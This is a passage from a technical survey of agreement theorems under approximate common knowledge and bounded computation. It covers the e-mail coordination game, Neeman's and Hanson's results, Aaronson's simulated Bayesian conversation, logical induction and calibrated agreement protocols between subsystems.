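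Suppose player 1 stays when conditions are normal. If player 2 receives nothing, either conditions are normal, with prior probability 0.8, or they are bad and the first e-mail went missing, with prior probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Player 2 therefore stays.

Now suppose player 1's computer has sent one e-mail and received no reply. Either the e-mail went missing, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Player 1 therefore thinks there is a 50.25% chance that the e-mail went missing, in which case player 2 stays. Switching would lose 2 with at least this probability and gain at most 1 otherwise, so player 1 stays. If player 2 has sent one reply and heard nothing more, player 2 faces the same odds about player 1 and also stays. The same argument applies to every number of e-mails. After 20 e-mails, both players know that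 conditions are bad, and each knows many layers of what the other knows, yet neither switches.

The exchange stops only when an e-mail goes missing, and each player thinks it slightly more likely that their own last e-mail went missing than that the reply did. A single e-mail with no confirmation works better. If player 2 switches on receiving it, player 1 expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 from switching, so both can safely switch. Endless automatic confirmations can therefore make it harder for subsystems on a network to coordinate.

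The players fail to coordinate their actions, but their probabilities for bad conditions are almost always close. Once the first e-mail arrives, both are certain that conditions are bad. If conditions are normal, player 1 knows it, and player 2, who has received nothing, gives bad conditions a probability of only about 0.25%. Their probabilities differ widely only if conditions are bad and the first e-mail is lost, which has a prior probability of 0.2%. The risk of losing a message has a similarly small effect on the nine-state dialogue. If message 3, A's second announcement of 1/3, has a 1% chance of being lost, then B has a 1% chance of being left at 1/2. A can resend the message until B replies. B's reply, message 4, may also be lost, but both estimates are already 1/3 by then, so the reasoners agree without common knowledge that they do.

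### Belief instead of knowledge

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with sufficiently strong belief. A reasoner p-believes an event if it assigns the event a posterior probability of at least p. An event is evident p-belief if, whenever it occurs, every reasoner p-believes it. An event C is common p-belief in the true state if some evident p-belief event F contains that state and every reasoner p-believes C throughout F.

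In the game with a single e-mail, "the e-mail arrived" is evident 0.99-belief, because when it occurs, player 2 is certain of it and player 1 gives it 99%. "Conditions are bad" is then common 0.99-belief. With endless confirmations, "conditions are bad" is not common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, however many e-mails arrive. Any set of states with bad conditions has one in which the exchange stopped earliest. In that state, one player thinks it more likely than not that the exchange stopped a step earlier, outside the set, so the set is not evident p-belief.

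Many layers of certainty can therefore coexist with very little common belief. Morris (1999) showed more generally that the standard definitions of common knowledge lead to very different notions when p-belief replaces knowledge.

Monderer and Samet proved that if the reasoners' posteriors for an event are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this to

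|A's posterior − B's posterior| ≤ 1 − p.

At p = 0.95, Neeman's bound limits the difference between the posteriors to 0.05, and the older bound limits it to 0.10. At p = 0.5, Neeman's limit is 0.5 and the older one is 1, which is no restriction.

Neeman's proof adapts Aumann's. Let E be the event whose probability A and B are assessing, S the set of states in which A p-believes the evident event F, and T the set in which B does. S is a union of cells of A's partition. A's posterior for E must be the same in all of them, because in a cell where it was different, A would be certain that the stated posteriors were wrong and could not p-believe them. A's posterior therefore equals the prior probability of E given S, and likewise B's equals the prior probability of E given T. Under the prior, T has probability at least p given S, and S has probability at least p given T. If m is the probability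 of E given the overlap of S and T, both posteriors lie between pm and pm + (1 − p), so they differ by at most 1 − p.

In the school comparison, S and T are schools that share at least 95% of their pupils. Their pass rates can differ only because of the pupils they do not share.

Neeman also gives an example that reaches the limit. For p = 0.95, it has three states with prior probabilities 1/21, 19/21 and 1/21. A's cells are {1,2} and {3}, and B's are {1} and {2,3}. The event is {1,2} and the true state is 2. A's posterior for the event is 1 and B's is 19/20 = 0.95. Each reasoner gives the true state a probability of 0.95, so {2} is evident 0.95-belief. Only state 2 produces this pair of posteriors, so the posteriors are common 0.95-belief. They differ by exactly 0.05, so no general bound for p = 0.95 could be smaller.

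### Estimates known only roughly

Neeman's theorem requires exact posteriors, but a subsystem might report only that its estimate is between 0.3 and 0.4. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) covers this case. If it is common knowledge that A's posterior lies in one range and B's in another, the ranges must overlap, so the two posteriors differ by at most the sum of the ranges' widths.

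They also allow for approximate common knowledge, using an event F that each reasoner can almost recognise. For each reasoner, some collection of its cells must match F except for a mismatch of at most a fraction s of F's probability. The posteriors must have their stated values in all but a fraction t of F. Then, as long as 3s + 2t ≤ 1, the stated values differ by at most

(2s + t) / (1 + s).

With s = t = 0, this is Aumann's theorem. With s = t = 0.05, the limit is about 0.14. Posteriors that are common 0.95-belief satisfy the conditions with s = t = 0.05/0.95, which gives a limit of 0.15, three times Neeman's. The newer theorem's advantage is that it also holds for a continuum of states, where any exact posterior may have probability zero.

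Another of their results bounds how much two reasoners can disagree by how well each predicts the other's posterior. Suppose that the mean squared error of each one's best prediction, taken over all states, is at most v. For an event with prior probability m, the mean squared difference between their posteriors is then at most 2√(v · m(1 − m)). If m = 1/2 and the predictions are typically off by 0.01, then v = 0.0001, and the posteriors typically differ by at most 0.1. This condition doesn't require a chain of "A knows that B knows", but the predictions must be good across all states. In state 1 of the nine-state example, both reasoners predict each other perfectly and still disagree, because their predictions fail in other states. Pawlowitsch and colleagues extend the result to long exchanges over noisy channels, in which reasoners who approach this level of prediction reach it in the limit.

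### What else must be common knowledge

Aumann's proof also needs common knowledge of some facts about the reasoners themselves. Lederman identifies four:

- which prior they share
- that each of them updates by conditioning on its evidence
- that each of them knows that it knows whatever it knows
- that each of them updates only on truths

Lederman constructs cases in which all of these facts are true in the actual state but one is not common knowledge. The reasoners then disagree even though their posteriors are common knowledge.

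His example for conditioning has six equally likely states. A's cells are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, B's are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}, and the event is {1,6}. The true state is 1. A's posterior for the event is 1/3 in both cells. In {1,2}, B conditions correctly and gets 1/2. In {3,4,5,6}, B should get 1/4 but would mistakenly give state 6 a probability of 1/2. B's posterior is therefore 1/2 in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge. B makes no mistake in the true state, but A can't rule out state 3, where B would make one.

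Uncertainty about the prior works in the same way. Again there are six states, but A's cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, B's are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and the event is {2,4,6}. A has a uniform prior, so A's posterior is always 1/2. B has the same prior in states 1 to 3, where B's posterior is 1/3. In states 4 to 6, B has a different prior, which makes state 5 four times as likely as any other state, and B's posterior is again 1/3. If the true state is 1, the reasoners share a prior, but this is not common knowledge. In another of Lederman's cases, it is common knowledge that the reasoners share a prior, but not which one, and they settle on posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2.

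The third assumption fails when perception is imprecise. In Lederman's example, Clarisse sees a rectangle from a distance and can't detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. If it measures 10 × 10 cm, she knows that it is not 11 × 10.5 cm. But she can't rule out that it is 10.5 × 10.5 cm, and if it were, she would not know that it is not 11 × 10.5 cm. So she knows something without knowing that she knows it. The experimenters choose the rectangle by rolling an eight-sided die. In two of the outcomes, a card narrows the choice to two rectangles, and her knowledge has no such gap. The sizes are arranged so that her posterior for "one of the extreme shapes" is 1/2 whatever the roll, while Walter, who sees nothing, stays at the prior probability of 5/8.

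Two states, α and β, are enough to show how the possibility of false beliefs can lead to disagreement. B is certain of β in both states, and A has no evidence. If β is true, B believes nothing false. But A allows that B may be mistaken and keeps α at its prior probability, while B gives it 0. Lederman considers this perhaps the most intuitive case, since people very often think that others may be mistaken.

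### Replies to Lederman

Lederman challenges the argument that public disagreement among rational people proves that their priors differ. He mentions two other ways to resist it. One could say that scientists who still disagree after decades of exchanging views are not fully rational, but he thinks almost nobody would then count as rational. One could also deny that they have common knowledge of each other's opinions. He finds this more promising and believes that common knowledge is rarer than people often claim, but he sets it aside because many researchers in the field disagree.

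One objection is that if pure thought can discover a single rational prior, fully rational reasoners might be expected to know which one it is. Lederman answers that someone can rationally be unsure of a mathematical truth that pure thought could establish, and that the right prior may depend on unknown physical facts. He concedes that if it is common knowledge that both reasoners are rational in the Bayesian sense, it is also common knowledge that they condition, so his case about conditioning requires some doubt about rationality.

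Another objection is that common knowledge seems impossible for someone who can know something without knowing that they know it. Lederman replies that this may happen with only some propositions, although some reasons for thinking it happens do lead to denying common knowledge altogether.

In 1997, the philosopher John Collins used the Reflection Principle to argue against the false-belief cases. The principle says roughly that someone who is certain they will later assign a claim a particular probability should assign it that probability now. On this view, no rational reasoner could give positive prior probability to a state in which it would hold a false belief. Lederman replies that the principle is plausible only for people who are certain that their future evidence will be true.

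### How large the remaining disagreement can be

Lederman's cases show that exact agreement can fail, but his argument doesn't limit the size of the disagreement. A small change to Aumann's proof gives a limit. Suppose that both reasoners' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, and let M be the smallest set of states that they commonly know to contain the true one. A always conditions correctly on the shared prior, so A's posterior is the event's prior probability given M. B does so except in a part of M that makes up a fraction η of its prior probability, so B's posterior is the event's prior probability given the rest of M. Leaving out that part changes the event's probability by at most η, which is therefore the most the two posteriors can differ. If both reasoners can go wrong, the limit is the sum of their two fractions.

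The case with α and β reaches this limit. If α has a prior probability of 5%, the posteriors for α are 0.05 and 0. The possible faults are far more likely in the other cases. η is 2/3 in the conditioning case, where the posteriors differ by 1/6; 1/2 in the six-state case about the prior, where they also differ by 1/6; and 3/4 in the Clarisse case, where they differ by 1/8.

The fraction η has to be measured after the reasoners have heard each other's estimates, because a surprising estimate can greatly increase it. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a forum post, gives an example in which A and B each learn the result of a coin toss from a private source that is right 99% of the time. A's source reports heads and B's reports tails. Each reasoner is sure of its own rationality but gives a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would insist on its answer regardless of the evidence. When they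 compare estimates, each raises this chance to about 93% and lowers its confidence in its own answer only from 99% to about 95%, so A gives heads about 95% and B gives it about 5%. Their priors also differ, because each is sure only of its own rationality.

Doubts of this kind do little harm if the goal is only (ε, δ)-agreement, which allows a small probability of a large disagreement. If both reasoners are in fact rational, their sources contradict each other only about 2% of the time, and otherwise their final estimates are almost identical. But the remaining disagreements occur exactly when their sources conflict.

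A developer who builds all of an AI system's subsystems can remove some of these doubts by giving every subsystem the same prior and update rule, along with the information that the others have them too. But the developer can't guarantee in advance that every sensor reading or retrieved document will be true. Each subsystem must then allow that another may have updated on something false, and their estimates can still differ by up to the probability of such an error.

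## What limited computation does to agreement

The last two sections mostly assumed that reasoners calculate their posteriors exactly, which is possible for few real problems. As Neyman explains, an exact posterior requires a sum or integral over a space with one dimension for each category of evidence, and this quickly becomes too large to compute. Weather forecasters use some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but their forecasts beyond ten days are worse than historical averages, partly because they lack measurements and partly because they lack computing power. Two forecasters can disagree because they have different measurements, or because one of them ran a finer simulation on the same measurements. Aumann's theorem covers only disagreements that come from different measurements.

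### A disagreement that the model cannot represent

Two reasoners, A and B, have the same prior and the same data, a random odd number N with 100 digits, and each estimates the probability that N is prime. A has no time to test N. About one in 115 odd numbers of this size is prime, so A gives a probability of 0.9%. B runs the Miller–Rabin test, a standard randomised test that takes a computer a fraction of a second. N passes 20 rounds, so B gives a probability of nearly 1.

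In Aumann's model, no prior or partition gives A a posterior of 0.9%. Arithmetic is the same in every state of the world, so the event "N is prime" is either all of Ω or the empty set. Its posterior is therefore 1 or 0 whatever cell a reasoner is in. An ideal Bayesian knows whether N is prime without running a test, just as it knows every other mathematical truth.

One repair is to add states that are mathematically impossible. Ω then contains states in which N is prime and states in which it is not, although only one kind can be real. A's 0.9% is a prior probability over these states, and B's test is an observation that tells them apart. Aumann's proof still works, because it uses only the addition of probabilities. But A must keep its probabilities consistent across the larger set. It should give equivalent mathematical claims the same probability, and finding out that two claims are equivalent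 can take as much work as settling either of them.

### Another reasoner's calculation as evidence

With the enlarged set of states, A can come to agree with B by ordinary updating, without doing any arithmetic on N. A prime passes every round of the Miller–Rabin test. A composite number passes a round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. If B reports that N passed, A's probability that N is composite falls from 99.1% to about one in 10 billion.

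To do this, A has to know B's method. Suppose B only had time to check that no number from 2 to 1,000 divides N. About 5% of the 100-digit numbers that survive this check are prime. So when B reports that N passed, A should move to a probability of about 5% or nearly 100% that N is prime, depending on the test B used.

A also needs to know how far B's calculation went beyond its own. If both reasoners have tried every divisor up to 1,000, each already assigns a probability of 5%, and neither should change its estimate on hearing that the other found none. If B continued to a million without finding one, its probability is about 11%, and A should adopt that figure.

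Finally, A has to trust the report. Suppose A thinks that B would wrongly report a composite number as prime one time in 1,000, because of a software bug or dishonesty. A's probability that the number is prime then rises only to about 90%, or to 47% if the error rate is one in 100. B may have good reason to be sure that its own test ran properly, so its probability stays near 1. Even a small doubt about the report leaves a large gap between A and B, because primes are so rare that false reports of a prime can be as common as true ones.

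Sometimes A can check B's answer with far less computation than B used to find it. If B has found a factor of N, A can confirm it with one division. If N passed B's primality test, A can run a few rounds of the test itself. Five passes would raise A's confidence that N is prime from 90% to above 99.9%, with a quarter of B's computation. But a long simulation or a forecast usually has no short check, so A has to rely on what it knows about B.

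### Sampling noise

Bounded reasoners often estimate a probability by drawing random states that fit their evidence and counting how often the event occurs. Suppose two reasoners have the same evidence, the exact posterior is close to 0.5, and each independently draws 100 samples. Each estimate then has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, and their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. One reasoner might estimate 0.53 and the other 0.46, even though they have the same evidence.

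The two reasoners can remove this kind of disagreement by averaging their estimates and both adopting the result. If the samples are independent, the average is the estimate that all 200 samples would have given. Without communicating, each would need about 5,000 samples to bring the typical difference down to 0.01. When the budgets differ, they should weight the estimates by the number of samples. If A gets 0.40 from 100 samples and B gets 0.50 from 10,000, the weighted average is 0.499. The simple average, 0.45, would be much worse than B's estimate alone.

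Averaging works here because the errors are independent and scatter around the right answer. In the primality example, by contrast, averaging 0.9% and nearly 100% gives about 50%, which neither reasoner's calculation supports. And if two reasoners use the same faulty simulation program, averaging reduces the noise but not the error caused by the fault.

### Hanson's Bayesian wannabes

Real disagreements usually involve both different data and limited computation. In his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this combination could let reasoners with a common prior agree to disagree. He calls his reasoners Bayesian wannabes, because they would be Bayesians if they could compute well enough. A wannabe's estimate equals its exact posterior plus an error. The error can vary with the wannabe's evidence in any way, so his result does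 not depend on a particular theory of how bounded reasoners think.

Hanson defines a reasoner's bias as its average error over a set of states, weighted by the prior. Suppose that it is common knowledge that A's estimate is at least γ higher than B's. As in Aumann's proof, the exact posteriors of both reasoners have the same average over M, the smallest set that they commonly know to contain the true state. So the errors must account for the whole of the average gap between their estimates:

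A's bias over M − B's bias over M ≥ γ.

Hanson makes two further assumptions. The first is that reasoners have "self-respect", meaning they estimate their own bias at close to zero. He justifies this by proving that a reasoner that minimises its expected squared error has zero bias, so one that noticed a bias in itself would correct for it. The second is that reasoners are "savvy", meaning they keep their estimates consistent with the inequality above.

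Suppose A says 0.7 and B says 0.4 throughout M. A has self-respect, so it estimates its own bias as 0. Because A is also savvy, it must then estimate B's bias as −0.3. B also has self-respect and estimates its own bias as 0. A and B therefore also disagree by 0.3 about B's bias.

B's bias is an average over all the states in M, so it is the same whichever state is true. The reasoners could in principle calculate it without looking at their private data. Hanson concludes that lasting disagreement can come from different priors, from not wanting to be Bayesian, from a lack of savvy or from a disagreement about pure computation, but not from any other difference in information. In the journal version, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), he says that the disagreement about the average error is similar in size to the original one.

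Hanson's theorem also covers reasoners who only nearly agree that they disagree. Its eight adjustable parameters relax assumptions such as perfect savvy and perfect self-respect. If more than one set M would fit, both reasoners must have the same one in mind.

One of his examples involves no private information. Two reasoners agree on the height and radius of a gold coin and on the price of gold per unit of volume, but they use different values for π, so they disagree about what the coin is worth. If one used 3.14 and the other 22/7, their valuations would differ by about 0.09%. The same thing happens in the four-state example if B always settles on 0.6 where the exact posterior is 0.5. B's bias is 0.1, and if B thinks its method is unbiased, A and B also disagree about the size of that bias.

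### How much Hanson's theorem settles

The argument relies heavily on self-respect. When A and B see that they are 0.3 apart, each could conclude that one of them must be biased but not know which. A might then estimate its own bias at +0.15 and B's at −0.15, which satisfies the inequality. But A would correct for its own bias and move to 0.55, and B would also move to 0.55 if it reasoned the same way. The disagreement lasts only if at least one reasoner trusts its own method more than the other's.

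The theorem does not make the disagreement any easier to resolve. To calculate B's bias, the reasoners would need B's exact posterior throughout M, and they disagreed because they could not calculate exact posteriors. Bias is easy to judge in the primality example because mathematicians have proved a limit on the test's error rate, but no such proof is available if A and B use two different climate models. Hanson also points out that a method may suit one reasoner's hardware, so each could understand the other's method perfectly and still keep its own.

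Disagreements that Hanson would class as computational may still depend partly on information. A reasoner's bias doesn't depend on the true state, but reasoners who can't calculate it have to estimate it, and the natural evidence is a record of past errors. If A has watched B's forecasts fail and B has kept no record, A has information that B lacks, and sharing it could narrow their disagreement.

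Hanson suspects that when reasoners openly disagree about a computation, one could pay the other to use an intermediate estimate and both would expect to gain, but he does not prove this. Aaronson notes a larger gap, which is that Hanson's theorem gives no procedure for reasoners who agree about all purely computational questions to reach agreement about other questions.

### Simulating a Bayesian conversation

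Aaronson gives a procedure by which bounded reasoners who share a prior can reach agreement. He first had to decide what should count as agreement. Two reasoners who ignore their data and always say 1/3 agree before they exchange a message, and if one of them always says 2/3 instead, they will never agree. So he wanted the reasoners to make a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians.

Aaronson's test for bounded reasoners uses a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the true state and the whole conversation and tries to judge whether the speakers were perfect Bayesians or bounded reasoners imitating them. The imitation succeeds if the probability of any given verdict differs between the two cases by at most a small number, such as 0.00001. Aaronson compares this to Alan Turing's proposal that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking. He considers the standard sufficient for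 an honest agreement but perhaps not necessary. A reasoner that meets it can talk to one with much more computing power, and the messages will be almost the same as if both were ideal.

Each reasoner has two subroutines. One calculates f, the quantity they want to estimate, for any fully described state. The other draws random samples of one reasoner's possible data, given the other's data. Aaronson measures the computation the imitation requires by counting calls to these subroutines.

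Agents with limited computation cannot imitate the protocols described earlier because of what Aaronson calls the knife-edge problem. Suppose A must send "high" if its estimate is above 0.5 and "medium" otherwise, and its exact posterior is 0.5000001. A would need tens of trillions of samples to be reasonably sure that the posterior is above 0.5. Aaronson notes that for some choices of f and the prior, the posterior is usually far closer to 0.5 than this, sometimes above it and sometimes below. A bounded speaker would then send the wrong message about half the time, and the referee would notice.

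He solves this by adding random noise to every message, including those of the perfect Bayesians. Each speaker rounds its estimate to a fine grid and then shifts it by a random amount. Smaller shifts are more likely, and the probability falls linearly to zero at a distance between ε/50 and ε/40. A slight error in the estimate therefore changes the probability of each message only slightly. If ε = 0.1, the noise extends at least 0.002 in each direction, so an error of 0.00001 in the estimate changes the probability of any set of messages by at most 0.5 percentage points.

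The shape of the noise matters because the listener must judge how likely each possible estimate was to produce the speaker's message. If all shifts up to some limit were equally likely, this probability would drop suddenly to zero at the limit, and a tiny change in the estimate could again make a large difference. Gaussian noise would also work, but Aaronson found it harder to analyse. The noise does not delay agreement much, since perfect Bayesians who use it (ε, δ)-agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages, twice the earlier bound.

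The imitators prepare for the conversation by building sampling trees. A draws K samples of what B's data might be. For each one, A draws K samples of what B, holding that data, would think A's data might be. A continues in this way, adding one level for each message in the conversation.

To send the first message, A averages f over the K samples at the top of its tree and adds noise. Suppose B receives 0.62. For each of its own K samples of what A's data might be, B uses the level below to estimate what A would have calculated. B gives full weight to samples whose estimate is about 0.62, less weight as the estimate moves away from 0.62, and none once the noise could not explain the difference. B's new estimate is the weighted average of f over its samples. To interpret B's reply, A must also work out how B would have interpreted the first message for each possible set of B's data, so later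 messages need deeper levels of the tree.

### The cost of the simulation

Aaronson proves that the imitation succeeds with a number of subroutine calls that does not depend on how much data the reasoners hold, though the time each call takes may.

The number of calls is nevertheless enormous. If B thought that a message had only a 1% chance of arriving, B needs about 100 samples to find even one case in which A would have sent it. After several surprising messages, almost none of the samples fit the conversation. Errors also build up from the bottom of the tree to the top. To control both problems, Aaronson needs a K that grows exponentially with the square of the number of messages, and the tree then contains about K multiplied by itself once for each message. The main term in the number of calls is

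(550/ε) raised to the power 8/(δ³ε⁶).

For ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson puts the number of calls at more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴, which has over 11,000 digits. (His formula gives a larger number, about 2⁴¹⁰⁰⁰.) These settings only guarantee that the estimates will be within 1/2 of each other at least half the time. For ε = δ = 0.1, the number of calls has about 30 billion digits.

Exchanging all the data would take far less work. Each reasoner would then know the complete state and could calculate f with a single call. If each holds a gigabyte, they send 16 billion bits in total. As with the two-bit messages, Aaronson's procedure is useful only when there is too much data to send.

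He gives two reasons to expect improvement. The first efficient algorithm for a problem is often very impractical, and later researchers usually improve it. He also conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could fall to 1/(δε²). But even then, for ε = δ = 0.1, 2^(1/(δε²)) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still impractical.

His other reason is more promising. The method takes so much computation because he assumes that reasoners can sample only from what they believed before the conversation, so they must discard every sample that doesn't fit what they have heard. A reasoner that could directly imagine the kind of data that would make B say 0.62 would need far fewer samples. Aaronson leaves open how much this would help, and whether less computation would be needed if the prior had a compact form, such as a network showing which variables directly influence which others. Two decades later, Neyman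 still lists computationally efficient agreement as an open question, although protocols that require reasoners only to be calibrated have since made progress on it.

### Whether one reasoner can sample the other's evidence

Aaronson assumes that A can sample what B would consider possible if B held some particular data. He calls this assumption debatable, since it seems to require a copy of B's subroutine. He replies that A already has to know B's information partition, and he sees no particular reason why A couldn't then sample from B's possible states as well as B can. He adds that people do something similar whenever they try to work out what someone else is thinking.

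But a reasoner can know exactly what a set contains and still be unable to draw a sample from it. Suppose that B's data is a pair of random 300-digit primes and A's data is their product. A knows B's partition, since each cell corresponds to one pair of primes. Only one pair fits A's product, so assuming that A can sample B's possible data means assuming that A can factor a 600-digit number, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time on existing computers.

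Sampling from the other reasoner's point of view can fail for more ordinary reasons. B might be a specialised program that has learned from millions of scans which images go with which diagnoses. A may know that B has this skill without having it itself. Even if A could run a copy of B, it would have to do so at almost every other level of the tree, which would take many times B's computing resources.

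A and B can still agree when the assumption fails. In the example with the primes, suppose the question is whether the smaller prime ends in 3. A can only assign a probability of 1/4, because the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 are about equally common. B knows the answer and announces 0 or 1, and if A trusts B, it adopts that number at once. Aaronson's theorem doesn't cover this conversation, since a perfect Bayesian in A's position would have known the answer from the start.

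His other subroutine calculates f for any fully described state. This assumption excludes the original primality example, in which both reasoners know N but A cannot calculate whether N is prime. The theorem covers reasoners that are too slow to average over a huge number of possible states, but not those too slow to work out what a single state implies.

### Logical induction

Researchers call this second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) developed a theory of how a single bounded reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted.

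A logical inductor is a program that assigns every mathematical statement a probability between 0 and 1 each day, while a separate process lists more and more proven theorems. Hypothetical traders can buy and sell shares in each statement at a price equal to its probability, and a share pays 1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

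Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each statement converges to a limit, and that these limits form a consistent set of probabilities, with 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. If an efficient program can list theorems, one for each day, the inductor's price for each theorem on its day approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by then. If the answers to a list of questions look random to every efficient strategy, and 10% of them are "yes", the inductor's prices approach 10%. A makes this kind of estimate about N when it has no time for a test.

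These guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't specify how long an inductor will take to reach a good estimate of any particular statement. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use.

The theorems in "Logical Induction" concern a single inductor, and none of them bounds the gap between two inductors with different computing budgets. But if two inductors work from the same growing list of theorems, their prices for any provable or refutable statement converge to the same limit, so they will eventually agree about it without exchanging a message. If the theorems can neither prove nor refute a statement, the logical induction criterion doesn't determine the limit, and the inductors can disagree forever.

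Two logical inductors with unequal computing budgets can also disagree on questions that do have answers. Suppose that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the first inductor and no exponential-time trader can exploit the second. Each day they price a new question. The answers look like coin flips to every polynomial-time strategy, but an exponential-time rule predicts them all. As the days pass, the first inductor's price for the new question will approach 1/2, and the second's will approach the right answer. They will eventually agree about each old question, but their prices for each new one will differ by about 1/2.

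The result in *Logical Induction* closest to an agreement theorem compares one inductor at two different times. Roughly, if the inductor today conditions on its own later price for a claim being above p, it gives the claim a probability of at least about p. It is deferring to a version of itself that has computed for longer, as A defers to B when B reports its test of N. But both versions are the same program, and this result too holds only in the limit.

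### Agents with unequal memory

In the single-author preprint *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) studies agents with different amounts of memory in an environment they cannot fully observe. Each agent's memory has a fixed number of possible states. Nixon groups all the observation histories that no agent with that much memory could tell apart. The result resembles an information partition, except that the agent's memory, not its evidence, determines the cells.

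Suppose that A has more memory than B, so that each of B's cells consists of one or more of A's. A sends B messages of R bits at each step, which allows 2ᴿ different messages. If one of B's cells contains more than 2ᴿ of A's, then A must send the same message for two histories that it treats differently, and B can't respond correctly to both. When all the cells are equally likely, the number of bits needed at each step is at least

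log₂(number of A's cells) − log₂(number of B's cells).

In a small test environment with five hidden states, an agent with 16 memory settings had 781 cells and an agent with one setting had 289, so the formula gives about 1.4 bits per step. Nixon found that errors fell sharply near this rate in simulations where the agents behaved randomly. When their behaviour was more structured, the required rate was up to 19 times lower.

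The theorem measures error by comparing the two agents' beliefs about the hidden state, their choices of action and the rewards they expect. Nixon claims that below the critical rate, the average error is at least the smallest difference between any two intentions that B confuses. The proof sketch shows only that B confuses two of A's intentions with some probability above zero. The average error is therefore above zero, but it could be very small if the histories that cause this confusion are rare.

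The result depends on both agents having the same history of observations, or on B's being a degraded version of A's. It therefore doesn't cover a system in which one part reads server logs and another reads customer complaints, because each has information the other lacks. The more precise estimates of the rate also assume that A's intentions are the same throughout each of its cells and that B's actions don't affect what A observes. Nixon presents the application to human oversight of AI as qualitative, since nobody has yet counted the cells of a real system.

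Nixon's minimum grows with the difference in memory, whereas Aaronson's bounds on messages and computation don't depend on the amount of data. The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. Suppose A knows which of eight disks has failed and B's memory can only record that some disk has failed. They agree that a disk has failed, but A still has to send B three bits before B can replace the right one.

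## Agreement among calibrated reasoners that are not Bayesian

Aaronson's bounded reasoners share a prior and imitate exact Bayesian updating, which takes an impractical amount of computation. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) study reasoners that need no prior, no Bayesian updating and no knowledge of how the other party thinks. Each only has to be calibrated in a sense that takes the other's messages into account. A simple learning algorithm can meet this condition, and two parties that meet it agree about as quickly as perfect Bayesians do.

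In the main example, one party is a diagnostic program and the other is a doctor, who notices things about patients that nobody has recorded as data. Neither could use the other's raw evidence, but they can exchange estimates.

### Calibration after a message

A reasoner is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction close to p come true. Nobody can judge calibration from a single case, so the parties face a long series of cases, one a day, and see the outcome of each.

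Suppose subsystem A reads server logs and subsystem B reads customer complaints, and each day both estimate the probability that the latest software update caused a fault. On 200 days, B's estimate is 0.4. The table groups these days by the estimate A had sent just before.

| A's message | Days | B's reply | Days with a fault | Corrected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.4 | 70 | 0.7 |
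| 0.1 | 100 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.1 |

There was a fault on 80 of the 200 days, so B is calibrated in the ordinary sense. But its estimate is too low after A sends 0.7 and too high after A sends 0.1, because B ignored A's message. If B learns from past outcomes to reply 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.1, the 0.3 gap between them disappears.

Collina and colleagues call the stronger condition conversation calibration. Take any round k in which B speaks and any two numbers v′ and v. Consider the days on which the conversation reached round k, A had sent v′ in the round before, and B replied v. B is conversation-calibrated if, for every such choice,

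sum over those days of (v − y) = 0,

where y is the day's outcome, 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. In other words, the event must occur on a fraction v of those days. A must meet the same condition in its own rounds.

The condition depends on the other party's last message but not on the rest of the conversation, which keeps it easy to meet. If each message can take ten values, there are 100 pairs of message and reply to check in each round, whereas there are 10²⁰ possible conversations of 20 messages.

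Exact calibration is unrealistic for a finite record, so the formal definition is looser. It groups the other party's messages into narrow ranges, such as 0.70 to 0.71, and allows a small distance to calibration within each range. This distance is the smallest total change to the estimates that would make them perfectly calibrated.

### The protocol round by round

Each day proceeds as follows:

1. A and B each receive their own data about the day's case.
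2. In round 1, A sends an estimate. It can come from any predictive model that A already has, calibrated or not.
3. In round 2, B replies with its own estimate, which must be calibrated given A's message.
4. If the two estimates differ by less than ε, the conversation stops. Otherwise A sends a new estimate in round 3, calibrated given B's reply, and they continue to take turns.
5. After the conversation stops, both parties see the outcome and add it to their records.

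A party corrects its estimates by keeping a separate record for each round and each range of messages. If A hears 0.403 in round 2, it consults its record of what happened on earlier days when it heard a number between 0.40 and 0.41 in that round. A learning algorithm attached to that record produces A's next estimate.

Collina and colleagues use an algorithm by Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Roth and Shi that works for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. It picks estimates from a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. For each grid point it keeps a running bias, the sum of estimate minus outcome over the days assigned to that point. A positive bias means the point has been too high. The algorithm finds two neighbouring points, the lower with a bias of zero or less and the upper with a bias of zero or more, and announces either one. Such a pair always exists, because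 an estimate of 0 can never be too high and an estimate of 1 can never be too low.

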